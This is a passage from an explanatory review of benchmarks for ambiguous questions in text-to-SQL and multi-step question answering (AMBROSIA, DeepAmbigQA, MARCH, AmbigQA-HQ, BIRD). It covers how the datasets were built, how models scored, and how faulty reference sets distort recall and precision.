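To build the databases, Saparina and Lapata started with a template for each type of ambiguity. The one for scope is a pair of sentences like "Each gym has many different classes. Among them, yoga is common to many gyms." OpenChat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, filled in the templates for each domain. The researchers kept 881 of its 1,883 suggestions, rejecting pairs such as "major studio" and "indie producer" because the two rarely make the same film.

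OpenChat then wrote the SQL commands that create the tables and fill them with rows. For attachment questions, its instructions required four kinds of row. In the film example, these are a horror film with the chosen budget, a horror film with another budget (*The Cellar*), a thriller with the chosen budget and a thriller with another budget. A program discarded databases that didn't run or didn't have the planned structure, and the researchers removed any that looked unnatural.

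For scope and attachment, a program also generated the queries, checked that they returned different, non-empty results, and produced a clumsy draft of the question, such as "What Name of Classes do we have for every Gyms?" Twenty crowdworkers who knew SQL turned these drafts into natural English and rewrote each question once for each reading.

To create the vague questions, the researchers temporarily merged two specific tables, such as "Bank" and "Branch", into one called "Banking Institution". Ten other annotators wrote questions and queries for the merged database, each question with one clear answer. The questions became vague when the researchers restored the original tables. They then made the query for each reading by replacing the merged names with the original ones.

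Saparina and Lapata reviewed all the submissions by hand but warn that some rewrites may still be unclear or unnatural. AMBROSIA and AmbiQT are both still used. For example, *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) tests on a subset of AMBROSIA with 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous questions, and on AmbiQT to check whether the results generalize.

### How models did in 2024

Llama 3 70B did best of the six models that Saparina and Lapata tested. Their headline result is that its recall was 31% on ambiguous questions and 66% on unambiguous ones. The 31% comes from a prompt that mentioned possible ambiguity and asked for a query for every reading, and the 66% comes from beam search with an ordinary prompt. With the first prompt for both kinds of question, Llama's recall was 30.7% and 64.5%, and GPT-4o's was 27.1% and 63.4%. All these models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current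 ones.

Much of the gap follows from models settling on one reading per question. The 1,277 ambiguous questions have 2,965 recorded readings, so a model that always found exactly one would have a recall of 43%. If its SQL were correct only 64.5% of the time, its recall would be about 28%, close to Llama's 30.7%.

The same calculation is more informative when done separately for each type. The third column of numbers below is the recall Llama would have had if it had answered one reading per question, as accurately as it answered the rewrites.

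| | Ambiguous questions | Rewrites | Expected from one reading | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 41.5 | 90.4 | 45.2 | 2.9 |
| Attachment | 12.7 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| Vagueness | 35.6 | 69.4 | 23.2 | 4.6 |

Llama did about as well on scope and attachment questions as a model that never found the second reading. It did considerably better on vague questions, so it must fairly often have found two of the three readings.

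Attachment questions have by far the lowest recall, but Llama also failed most often on their rewrites. These questions often need a UNION, which combines the results of two queries into one table. Llama tended to write the two halves as separate queries, even though the researchers had added an instruction to show everything in one table. A low score on attachment questions therefore mostly reflects trouble with SQL.

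The prompt led Llama to write an average of 2.4 different queries per ambiguous question, which gave 2.0 different results, so stopping after one query doesn't explain the readings it missed. The extra queries seldom matched a second recorded reading. Llama wrote almost as many queries for the unambiguous rewrites, an average of 2.3, with 1.7 different results. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, it answered yes for 81% of the ambiguous questions and 74% of the unambiguous ones.

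For example, "What kind of crop does each farm offer?" can mean each farm's crops or the crops common to all the farms. Llama gave two correct queries for the first reading and none for the second. The two queries differed only in DISTINCT, which removes duplicate rows. In a sample of 50 failures, 34% involved variations on a single query, much like T5-3B's outputs on AmbiQT.

When Llama found at least one reading, it was usually the same kind of reading:

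| | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A separate list for each: 83.5% | What all of them share: 16.5% |
| Attachment | The condition covers both groups: 98.2% | It covers only one group: 1.8% |
| Vagueness | One of the two specific things: 83.5% | Both together: 16.5% |

For scope questions, this looks like a real preference, because Llama could usually write the query for the shared items even though it is longer. Llama got 90.4% of the scope rewrites right. Half of all scope rewrites ask for the shared items, so even if all its errors were in that half, it got about 81% of that half right. The attachment results don't support the same conclusion, because Llama got only 24.0% of the rewrites right and may have been unable to write most of the queries for the less common reading.

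Adding a solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's recall on ambiguous questions from 27.1% to 31.3% and Llama's from 30.7% to 32.4%. Adding a definition and an example of each type of ambiguity raised Llama's recall to 35.0%, but nobody could supply definitions for every type a real user might produce. Researchers have since sorted models' misses on AMBROSIA by cause and trained models on its questions.

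### Ambiguity in a chain of steps

Some questions need several steps, with the answer to one step used in the next. If each step can be understood in two ways, three steps allow up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In general, a chain whose steps have $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$ readings allows at most

$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

When a question has more than one ambiguous term, often far fewer readings make sense than there are possible combinations. *MARCH* gives the example "What is the best-selling pickup sold by the manufacturer of the 'Mustang'?" The Mustang can be a Ford car or a Fender guitar, and a pickup can be a truck or the part of an electric guitar that detects the strings' vibrations. Of the four combinations, only the Ford truck and the Fender guitar part are plausible. A model that considers only Ford when identifying the manufacturer has no cue that "pickup" is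 also ambiguous.

*DEEPAMBIGQA* has questions with this kind of structure, though only one name in each is ambiguous. Half of its 3,600 questions contain a name that fits several films, people or other things. The researchers built the questions using Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They took the ambiguous names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list things that share a name.

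A program first builds an executable plan, a series of steps such as following a relation ("the cast of this film"), filtering a list or finding what two lists have in common. One plan finds the cast of *City of God* and then the films those people directed. The program runs the plan once for each film with that title. For the 2002 film, it returns two films, including *The Dead Girl's Feast*, and for the 2011 film, it returns four, including *Lucifer*. GPT-5-mini then turns the plan into an English question.

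On average, an ambiguous question in DeepAmbigQA has 3.3 readings and about ten answers across them, and some questions have as many as 14 readings. The plan guarantees that the answers follow from Wikidata, but facts missing from Wikidata are also missing from the reference set. Three annotators also checked 90 of the ambiguous questions and found an average correctness of 91.2%. To save effort, they checked only whether each listed film or person led to at least one answer, so this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were complete.

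The researchers tested ten models with a search tool that returned 15 passages from Wikipedia at a time. The prompt asked for a separate set of answers for each plausible reading. Their scores are averages over the questions:

| | Unambiguous: precision | Unambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: precision | Ambiguous: recall | Ambiguous: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84 | 45 | 84 | 25 | 3 |
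| Qwen3 8B | 84 | 55 | 85 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90 | 64 | 87 | 44 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 71 | 91 | 48 | 13 |

Recall here is measured over the pooled answers from all readings, not over the readings themselves. If one film leads to eight answers and its namesake to two, a model that overlooks the namesake can still get 80%. As a rough estimate, if GPT-5 found 71% of the answers under each reading it considered, its 48% recall would mean those readings contained about two thirds of all the answers. The true share could be lower, because the ambiguous questions need slightly fewer steps than the others.

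One question asks which actors in the film *The Island* have had an Academy Award nomination. The models failed on it in different ways:

- GPT-4o-mini considered only the 2005 film.
- Qwen3 4B answered for *Shutter Island*.
- Qwen2.5 7B noted that there were several films with the title, then chose the 1980 one and named only Michael Caine.
- GPT-5 gave separate lists for the 2005 and 1980 films.

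Qwen2.5 clearly knew of a second reading and left it out, even though the prompt had asked for all of them.

In 71% of GPT-5's failures, the passages it retrieved were missing some of the answers. When the researchers had GPT-5 write out the possible meanings before searching, its recall on ambiguous questions rose from 48% to 61%, with almost no change in precision. On unambiguous questions, recall rose only from 71% to 74%. GPT-5 wrote these meanings from its own knowledge, so it could have found many of the missing readings from the start.

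### Two answers chosen by models

MARCH contains 2,209 questions that can be ambiguous at any step. The ambiguity was already present in the source questions, which come from MuSiQue, a dataset that chains simple questions into longer ones. The researchers asked four language models which MuSiQue questions were ambiguous, and kept only those where all four agreed on the type of ambiguity. GPT-4.1 then wrote the rewrites and answered them from Wikipedia passages, and the other three models had to approve every part of each item.

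Each question has two recorded answers. Five annotators checked 60 items and found about 90% of them valid in every respect. Their agreement on whether a question was ambiguous is hard to judge because the paper gives a kappa of 0.92 in one place and 0.59 in another.

The researchers tested three models with several search methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching. CLARION, their own system, first writes out the readings, as it did on ASQA. The scores are STR-EM, the share of recorded answers that appear word for word in the output.

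| | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 21.0 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| One search with the original question | 25.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| ReAct | 21.0 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| CLARION | 38.7 | 29.1 | 31.5 |

A system that always gave exactly one of the two answers would score 50%, so these systems did much worse than they would have from collapse alone. Qwen3 with ReAct scored 21.0%, so it must have given neither recorded answer to at least 58% of the questions. Some of the answers counted as misses may have been correct but worded differently. A quarter of the recorded answers are at least 15 tokens long, and few systems would reproduce a phrase that long exactly. Two graduate students with unrestricted web search scored 73% on a sample of 60 questions.

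*MARCH* attributes the low scores to early choices that hide later readings. The same three models with ReAct averaged 82% on ASQA, where the questions are ambiguous but need only one step. But on the original MuSiQue, which has one recorded answer per question, they gave exactly that answer only 13% of the time, though their answers shared many words with it. Answering in several steps was hard even without the ambiguity, and the results don't show how much each contributed to the low scores.

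CLARION's results are better evidence that models commit early to one reading. Without the step that writes out the readings, Qwen3's score fell from 38.7% to 25.1%. GPT-5 also improved on DeepAmbigQA with a similar step. However, CLARION was slower than ReAct, taking 9.0 seconds per question with Qwen3 compared with 3.8.

### Certain readings, unlikely questions

Researchers can find out why a model missed a reading much more easily when the ambiguity was deliberately written into the question. With AmbigQA, they would first have to check whether the missed reading belonged in the reference set.

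But researchers know only about the ambiguity they added on purpose, and a question can also be ambiguous in ways they didn't intend. AMBROSIA counts the request "For every program, list the activity descriptions" as unambiguous. Llama wrote one query that showed only the activity descriptions and another that also showed each program's description. Both counted as wrong because the recorded query shows the program's name. The request never mentions the name, and the prompt had told the model not to add unrequested columns. Wrong columns appeared in 29% of the failures that Saparina and Lapata sampled, and some of those queries may also be reasonable readings.

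Building questions to be ambiguous also doesn't show how likely each reading is. Someone who asks what activities each gym offers almost certainly wants a list for each gym, yet AMBROSIA gives the other reading equal weight. The people who wrote the questions and rewrites already knew which readings to express, so their work doesn't show whether an ordinary user would think of both.

Questions made from plans can also be grammatical but hardly anybody would ask them. DeepAmbigQA includes "Which genres are shared by Americano and Sleepless in Seattle?", with one answer for a 2011 film called *Americano* and another for a 1916 film called *The Americano*. One MARCH question describes a person who went to California during the gold rush, identifying California only by its climate, and asks which city borders the place where that person worked. A huge number of people fit that description, but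 the reference set has two cities, Brooklyn and Traverse City, and CLARION got no credit for "Stockton".

Real requests are often ambiguous too. Bhaskar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that up to 87% of queries in a collection from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were underspecified. *MARCH* classes 62% of a sample of 2,085 real chatbot queries as ambiguous, and 13% as both ambiguous and multi-step. These rates depend heavily on what counts as ambiguous, and a request that leaves out a date or a column name may be nothing like the questions in AMBROSIA or MARCH.

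## How complete and correct the reference sets are

No dataset records every reading that a sentence could have in principle, because there are far too many. *Regular Tree Grammars as a Formalism for Scope Underspecification* (Koller, Regneri and Thater, 2008) reports that 5% of the sentences in the Rondane Treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences, had at least 650,000 analyses each. Liu and colleagues cite this count. Even "But that would give us all day Tuesday to be there" has about 65,000 readings under one large computer grammar of English, according to *Semantic Theory* (2005), a set of lecture slides by Pinkal and Koller.

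The number of readings grows quickly because words like "every" and "most" can take effect in different orders. "Most politicians can fool most voters on most issues most of the time" has four such expressions, which allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In Pinkal and Koller's slides, the sentence continues with a second clause that has four more. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 combinations, close to the 600 readings they give for the whole sentence.

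Different quantifier orders can also mean the same thing, as both orders do in "A student read a book". Every dataset therefore needs a rule for which readings count. In AmbiEnt, a reading counts only if it changes the label, and AmbigQA's workers listed at most the three most recent events. Asking people whether a reading is possible isn't enough to decide which readings count, since AmbiEnt's workers accepted almost half of the machine-made distractors.

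"Every plausible reading" can therefore only mean every reading that passes a dataset's own rule. Even by that standard, some published reference sets leave out readings that pass the rule, and some include readings that don't.

### Three tests for a rewrite

Tang and colleagues produced a hand-corrected set of 100 questions called AmbigQA-HQ. They took 96 from AmbigQA and wrote four to cover other kinds of ambiguity. They checked each question's answers against authoritative sources and its rewrites against the three tests illustrated earlier with the *Jungle Book* question.

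In the table below, $W(x)$ is the set of valid answers to the original question $x$, and $y_c$ is the answer to the rewrite $c$.

| Test | Requirement | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | $c$ has exactly one correct answer, $y_c$ | Split a rewrite with several answers | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? |
| Faithfulness | $y_c$ belongs to $W(x)$ | Remove the rewrite | When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? |
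| Answer equivalence | $c$ and $c'$ count as one if $y_c = y_{c'}$ | Merge the rewrites | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? |

For a question about when *The Haves and the Have Nots* started, AmbigQA listed the 2013 start of the television series, the 2011 start of the stage play and the 2017 dates of episodes 105 to 107. Tang and colleagues removed the episode dates because someone asking when a series started would not want the date of its 105th episode. For a question about "Total Eclipse of the Heart", AmbigQA had six rewrites. The answer to four was Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced the song, and the answer to the other two was Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. AmbigQA-HQ has one rewrite for each of them.

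The tests check only answers, so a rewrite can pass them and still be about something else. For example, "Who played Natasha Romanoff in the Marvel films?" could pass as a rewrite of the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, because its one answer, Scarlett Johansson, is also a valid answer to that question. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say it doesn't matter in practice, because they base each rewrite on the original question as well as the answer.

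### Questions that turned out not to be ambiguous

Tang and colleagues also asked whether each question had more than one valid answer as originally worded. "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" passed, because it is a fruit in botany and a vegetable in cooking. A question about when the Ottoman Empire took over Palestine also passed, because the empire took it over twice.

Tang and colleagues ruled that "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" is not ambiguous, although AmbigQA has three rewrites of it, for versions released in 2017, 2016 and June 2014. They argue that "latest" selects one version and that adding a year changes the question. They excluded two other questions for similar reasons. AmbigQA had split a question about who has the most likes on Instagram by year, and had added a rewrite about the first woman to a question about who landed the first quadruple jump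 in figure skating. A question about when and where the Winter Olympics began has two parts but only one reading.

The iPhone ruling seems right, because someone who asks for the latest version wants the one that is current when they ask, and none of AmbigQA's three answers has been current for years. A model that gave the correct version today would have a recall of zero against the original annotation.

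The same argument may apply to many other questions. In the sample that Min and colleagues sorted by type, 13% were ambiguous about time. Their example was a question about the release date of the new *Family Guy* season. If "new" works like "latest", that question also has only one reading at any given time. Its reference set would then need one answer and the date the question was asked, rather than an answer for each of three seasons.

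### Two versions of one reference set

AmbigQA had two rewrites of the question about the girl in the "Legs" video. One was about the salesgirl, played by Wendy Frazier. The other was about the "Eliminator girls", and its answer was Danièle Arnaud, Jeana Tomasino and Kymberly Herrin. The second rewrite fails the uniqueness test, so Tang and colleagues replaced it with three that each identify one of the women by her hair or clothes. AmbigQA-HQ therefore has four readings of the question.

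If a model names two of the women, its recall on the original version depends on which two it names and on whether the scorer accepts any one name for the three-name answer or requires all three. In the table, each recorded answer counts at most once.

| The model names | Original, lenient | Original, strict | AmbigQA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier and Tomasino | 2/2 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
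| Tomasino and Herrin | 1/2 = 50% | 0/2 = 0% | 2/4 = 50% |

The new version is clearly more consistent, since the same kind of answer always scores 50% on it but can score anything from 0% to 100% on the original. However, the question may not have four readings, because a person who asks about "the girl" presumably has one particular woman in mind. A model that names all four has more or less listed the video's cast, and the person still has to work out which of them they meant.

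### What a faulty reference set does to the scores

Suppose a question has three valid readings, A, B and C, and a model lists the answers for A and B. Only the reference set changes between the rows below. D is a reading that the annotators should not have recorded.

| Recorded readings | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% | 80% |
| A, B (C missing) | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 100% |
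| A, C (B missing) | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | 50% |
| A, B, C, D (D spurious) | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% | 67% |

Suppose a request has three plausible readings, A, B and C, and a model gives A and B. If the annotators also missed C, the model gets a perfect score for an incomplete answer. If they recorded A and C but missed B, the omission lowers the model's precision and recall even though B is correct. If the annotators include a reading that isn't plausible, the model's recall falls unless it gives that reading too, in which case it gets credit for a mistake.

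Missing readings don't always make recall too high. Let a question have $t$ valid readings, of which the model finds $k$, and suppose the dataset leaves out one reading at random. With probability $k/t$ the model had found that reading, and its measured recall is $(k-1)/(t-1)$. Otherwise its measured recall is $k/(t-1)$. The average is

$$\frac{k}{t}\cdot\frac{k-1}{t-1} + \frac{t-k}{t}\cdot\frac{k}{t-1} = \frac{k}{t}$$

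which is the true recall. So omissions overstate recall on average only if the model is less likely to find the missing readings than the recorded ones. That is probably the usual case, since an obscure reading is easy for both annotators and models to overlook. A model that knows more than the annotators could have the opposite problem.

Duplicates give one reading more weight than another, as with Khal Drogo in ASQA. If a scorer checks each rewrite separately, a model that names only Jim Steinman for "Total Eclipse of the Heart" would get 67% recall (4/6) on the old annotation, while a model that names only Bonnie Tyler would get 33%. After the merge, both would get 50%.

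Spurious readings affect full coverage the most, because a model that gives only correct answers can't reach it on a question with even one spurious reading. If each recorded reading had an independent 5% chance of being spurious, a perfect model would reach full coverage on only 81% (0.95⁴) of the questions with four recorded readings.

Nobody knows what percentage of AmbigQA's reference sets contain errors. Tang and colleagues give examples of each kind of fault but no overall error rate, and their examples can't be used to estimate one because they chose the questions for their own purposes.

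Their experiments provide some indirect evidence. In one, they asked models to list all plausible answers and scored each model only against the recorded answers it could reliably give when shown the rewrite.

| | Precision, AmbigQA | Precision, AmbigQA-HQ | Recall, AmbigQA | Recall, AmbigQA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.1 | 60.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.1 | 68.6 |

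Tang and colleagues think annotation errors in AmbigQA probably explain most of the difference in scores. Precision was much lower on AmbigQA while recall was similar, as one would expect if AmbigQA left out many valid answers that the models gave. But the scoring rules could produce the same pattern. If a model couldn't answer any of a question's rewrites, its list got a precision of 0% and a recall of 100%, so a set of more obscure questions would also have low precision and high recall. Scoring the same answers to the same 96 questions against both annotations would distinguish between the two explanations.

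Even the corrected set may be incomplete. Tang and colleagues added readings they thought were missing, but they say they can't guarantee they found them all.

### An audit of BIRD

Some of the most widely used benchmarks record only one reading per question, so they omit any other valid reading. BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, records one query per question. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) measured how often a second reading would change the answer.

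They first looked for development questions that leave a choice open, such as whether to return all the rows that tie for first place. A question counted as open if neither its wording nor BIRD's hints contained a word that settles the choice. They then edited the recorded query to follow the other reading and ran both versions. They could do this for 664 questions, and the answer changed for 156 of them, about a tenth of all the development questions.

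How ties were handled changed about a quarter of the answers, but the choice of what to count made the largest difference. One question is how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a partner bank called AB. Answering it requires joining the accounts table to the transactions table, which produces one row per transaction. BIRD's query counts those rows and returns 2,260, whereas counting each account once gives 55.

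Xu and colleagues then put 137 questions with changed answers to two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna). Two of the paper's authors checked whether the second reading was valid and kept 79 of the questions, which gives 316 answers across the four models. BIRD's scoring accepts 80 of these answers, or 25%. Of the 236 it rejects, 99 match the other reading, so accepting both readings raises accuracy to 57%.

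Nearly all of this increase came from ties and counting. On those questions, 90 answers matched the other reading and only 37 matched BIRD's. On 17 of the 79 questions, all four models gave the other reading, and BIRD marked every one of them wrong. These are some of the 17:

| The question asks for | BIRD's answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tallest superhero | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
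| The *Coldsnap* cards with the highest converted mana cost | 1 card | 12 tied cards |
| The number of banned cards with a white border | 258 rows | 89 cards |
| The number of males with a normal level of a liver enzyme | 1,924 lab records | 45 patients |

Xu and colleagues treat these as questions with two valid readings, but some are better described as errors in BIRD. Hardly anybody who asks how many of the patients are male wants the number of lab records, so BIRD's answer of 1,924 looks like a mistake. The superhero question is not ambiguous by Lee, Park and colleagues' test, because the two equally tall heroes are both correct answers under the same reading, and BIRD left one of them out. *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering* (Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues, 2026) does count ties as a type of ambiguity, which makes more sense for a request such as "list the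 top three" when several people are tied for third place.

The increase from 25% to 57% therefore comes partly from real ambiguity and partly from errors in the recorded queries. In both cases the model loses credit for a reasonable answer, but a benchmark's maintainers would fix an ambiguous question by adding a second query and fix a wrong query by replacing it.

The 79 questions are also a small and unusual part of BIRD. The 99 extra correct answers average about 25 per model, and BIRD has roughly 1,500 development questions, so accepting them would raise a model's overall score by less than two percentage points. The real effect could be larger, because the researchers' program detects only some kinds of choice. For example, it doesn't detect when a word fits several columns. A question about schools in Riverside returns 6, 60 or 7 rows, depending on whether "Riverside" is the district,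 the county or the city.

The wording of BIRD's questions causes many more errors than ambiguity alone does. On 100 questions that Xu and colleagues had set aside, the four models answered 49% to 74% correctly with the original wording, and 96% to 100% correctly when an exact description of the recorded query replaced the question. The exact description also specifies details such as which columns to show, so the difference is only an upper limit on the errors that ambiguity causes.

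Separating the causes was hard. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each assign a cause to every failure in another group of questions, and the two models assigned the same cause to only 53% of the failures. Opus attributed 16 failures to an open choice, and GPT-6 Sol attributed 35.

### The conventions behind the references

A benchmark with one answer per question has to choose between the readings somehow. Xu and colleagues found that the choice usually follows a convention that the authors of the questions never stated. The two simplified queries below both find the tallest superhero:

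```sql
SELECT name FROM heroes ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 1;

SELECT name FROM heroes
WHERE height = (SELECT MAX(height) FROM heroes);
```

If a question asks for the tallest hero, one query sorts the heroes by height and keeps one row, even if several are equally tall. Another returns every hero tied for tallest. When a question leaves this choice open, the reference queries written for BIRD return one row more than 90% of the time, and so do those written for Spider. But Spider also contains questions from two older datasets, Geo and Restaurants, whose reference queries return one row for only 21 of 247 open questions.

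Counting follows a similar pattern. BIRD's recorded queries count joined rows in most of the open questions. None of the 39 recorded queries for the Academic, IMDB and Yelp questions, which Spider also imported, does so. A model that counts joined rows could therefore be marked correct on BIRD and wrong on those parts of Spider for a question with the same wording.

On other choices, such as whether "between" includes both ends of a range, every group of authors takes the same reading at least 91% of the time. This agreement is decent evidence that the other reading is rare, so there is little reason to add it to a reference set. Where the groups disagree, each follows its own convention in both its training and test questions. A system trained on a benchmark's examples can therefore learn the convention and score better on the test without understanding the questions any better.

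### Weighting readings by likelihood

AmbigQA's formula gives every recorded answer the same weight, so the London premiere of the first Harry Potter film counts as much as its release in cinemas. A reference set could instead record how likely each answer is.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, two datasets that give each answer a probability. They estimated the probabilities from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in large text collections such as Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. As *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) points out, these estimates don't depend on any model's predictions.

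Tomov and colleagues wanted the probabilities in order to tell whether a model is ignorant or the question really has several answers. If $p^*$ is the recorded distribution of answers and $p$ is the model's, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{from the question}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{from the model}}$$

The first part is the entropy of the recorded answers, which is 0.63 for the *Frozen* question whatever the model does. The second part is zero if the model answers "Elsa" two thirds of the time and "Anna" one third, about 0.06 if it gives each name half the time, and about 0.9 if it answers "Elsa" 99% of the time. Tomov and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate the second part from the model's answers alone. An even split between two names could be correct for a question with two answers, or it could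 reflect the model's uncertainty about a question with one.

This is a good argument for recording probabilities when measuring a model's uncertainty, but it applies less directly to recall over readings. Tomov and colleagues say they study ambiguity that no clarification could resolve, such as which of several suitable drugs to take for type 2 diabetes. The *Frozen* question also has a single reading, which both princesses satisfy. In AmbigQA's question about Clay Matthews, however, the user means one player or the other, and a clarification would settle which.

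Likelihoods could still be used to weight recall. If reading $i$ has the weight $w_i$, the weights add up to 1 and $F$ is the set of readings that the model found, then

$$\text{weighted recall} = \sum_{i \in F} w_i$$

Equal weights give ordinary recall. If each reading is weighted by the share of users who mean it, weighted recall is the chance that a random user finds the answer they wanted. A model that leaves out the Leicester Square premiere would lose very little weighted recall, which seems fair.

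The disadvantage of weighting readings by how many users mean them is that a model can score well while giving only the most common one. If a request has two readings and 95% of users mean the first, a model that only gives that reading has a weighted recall of 95%, compared with 50% under equal weights. The other 5% of users get an answer to a question they didn't ask, and may not notice. Where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, equal weights may be the better choice even though they exaggerate how common the rare reading is.

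Text counts are also a doubtful source for the weights, because how often people write about something can differ a lot from how often they mean it when they ask a question. For example, a film's premiere may get more coverage than its general release even if no more people want to know its date. Three of the five researchers behind AmbigQA-HQ also worked on *The Illusion of Certainty*, yet AmbigQA-HQ treats all the recorded answers equally. Tang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work.

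Plausibility ratings like those in AmbiStory come closer to what people mean, but researchers would have to collect them for every reading, and could only do so for readings that annotators had already written down.

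## Whether a missed reading is unknown or unreported

A complete and correct reference set shows which readings a model left out, but not why. The model may lack the knowledge or skill to answer under a missing reading. It may also be able to answer but have left the reading out, in which case a different prompt might be enough to recover it.

Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model the ambiguous request and, for each reading, a specific request worded to allow only that reading. If the model answers a specific request correctly but omits that reading when it answers the ambiguous one, a lack of knowledge or skill is very unlikely to be the reason.

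Llama 3 70B's results on AMBROSIA already suggested this, but they are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether the model could answer the particular readings it missed.

### One average, two results

Xu and colleagues used a system they named SpecBridge to generate 204 tests that make the comparison one request at a time. One of its open requests is for the "average rental price per day" of films with each age rating. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging their daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00 per day, but dividing their average price of $6 by their average rental length of four days gives $1.50.

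If film $i$ costs $p_i$ for $d_i$ days and there are $n$ films, the two readings are

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{d_i} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i d_i} = \frac{\sum_i d_i \cdot (p_i/d_i)}{\sum_i d_i}$$

The two readings differ because A counts every film equally, while B gives more weight to films with longer rentals, as the last expression shows. In the database that Xu and colleagues used, G-rated films average 0.668 under A and 0.597 under B, and R-rated films average 0.662 under A and 0.616 under B. G-rated films are therefore more expensive than R-rated ones under A but cheaper under B.

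Each test is a request set with three requests that differ only in the wording of this one choice:

| Request | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, for A | The average of each film's daily price | A |
| Specific, for B | Average price divided by average duration | B |
| Open | The average rental price per day | A and B |

Suppose an ambiguous request has two readings, A and B. If a model answers incorrectly when asked specifically for B, it can't compute B. If it answers that request correctly but omits B when given the ambiguous request, it has failed to report B. If it offers B when asked specifically for A, the extra reading is a false alarm.

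All four models that Xu and colleagues tested gave A in answer to the open request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also gave B.

A choice like this can greatly change a result. Xu and colleagues cite a well-known study of public debt that averaged economic growth within each country before averaging across countries, so one year in New Zealand counted as much as decades elsewhere. Weighting each year equally and correcting some data errors changed the calculated average growth in highly indebted countries from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

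### How the request sets were made

To test choices that real questions leave open, Xu and colleagues looked for them in models' failures on BIRD and Spider. If a model failed on a question but succeeded when given an exact description of the recorded query, the question's wording had caused the failure, sometimes by leaving a choice open. For example, "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" doesn't specify whether to rank districts by their best school or by the average over all their schools.

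The researchers didn't reuse the benchmark questions as specific requests, because those questions often leave other details unstated too. A wrong answer could then have come from any of the gaps. Instead, a program wrote new queries for 12 existing databases and described every step of each query in words. The rest of the process had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the tested models, chose a fitting choice from the collected examples and edited the query to follow the other reading.
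2. A program ran both queries and rejected the pair if the results were the same.
3. Opus listed what the three requests had to share, then wrote all three from that plan.
4. Opus and Sonnet checked every request against both readings. Both models had to accept each specific request for its own reading only, and at least one had to accept the open request for both readings.

In a trial with 60 tasks, the requests kept all their shared details in 52 cases with the plan from step 3 and in 32 without it.

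This process produced 307 request sets. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed them without seeing any model's answers, and kept the 232 for which a reasonable analyst could have meant either reading. They rejected all 17 sets about whether a date range with "between" includes its end dates, for instance, because nearly everybody who writes such queries includes them. Finally, the researchers dropped the kinds of choice for which fewer than 1% of the relevant BIRD and Spider queries follow the less common reading. That left 204 sets:

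| What is open | Sets | Example | The two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | 61 | Average rental price per day | Average of daily prices, or average price over average duration |
| What to count | 47 | Number of attendees at events of each status | Attendance records (297), or different people (30) |
| Cutoffs | 42 | The higher-value invoices, with 3.98 as the cutoff | With or without invoices of exactly 3.98 |
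| Missing values | 29 | Club members grouped by major | With or without a group for members who have no major |
| Ties | 24 | The top 10 films by copies in stock | 10 films, or all 72 that reach the tenth-highest count |
| Negation | 1 | Invoices with transactions "without the type 'Payment'" | No payments at all, or at least one other transaction |

Since Claude models wrote and checked the requests, they might have had an advantage in answering them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol rewrite the open requests in 60 sets, and no model's results changed significantly. Their own review of the sets also made little difference, as the models did only slightly better after it.

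A more serious objection is that some missed readings may not matter. In one example, the two readings return 242 and 241 trade records, and few people would want a model to interrupt its answer to point out the difference. Someone who asks for the top 10 films probably wants ten films, even if ties bring the list to 72. A short note about the tie would help them more than a second list.

### What the four models returned

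The prompt was the same for open and specific requests. It asked for a query, a short note on any important assumption the model had to make, and queries for any other supported readings. It also told the models not to invent alternatives. They could give one main query and up to two others.

The table shows how often each model returned both readings of an open request, counting only the sets where that model had answered both specific requests correctly. The last column covers only the cutoff sets and the one negation set. For that column, the models could try out queries on the database before answering the specific requests.

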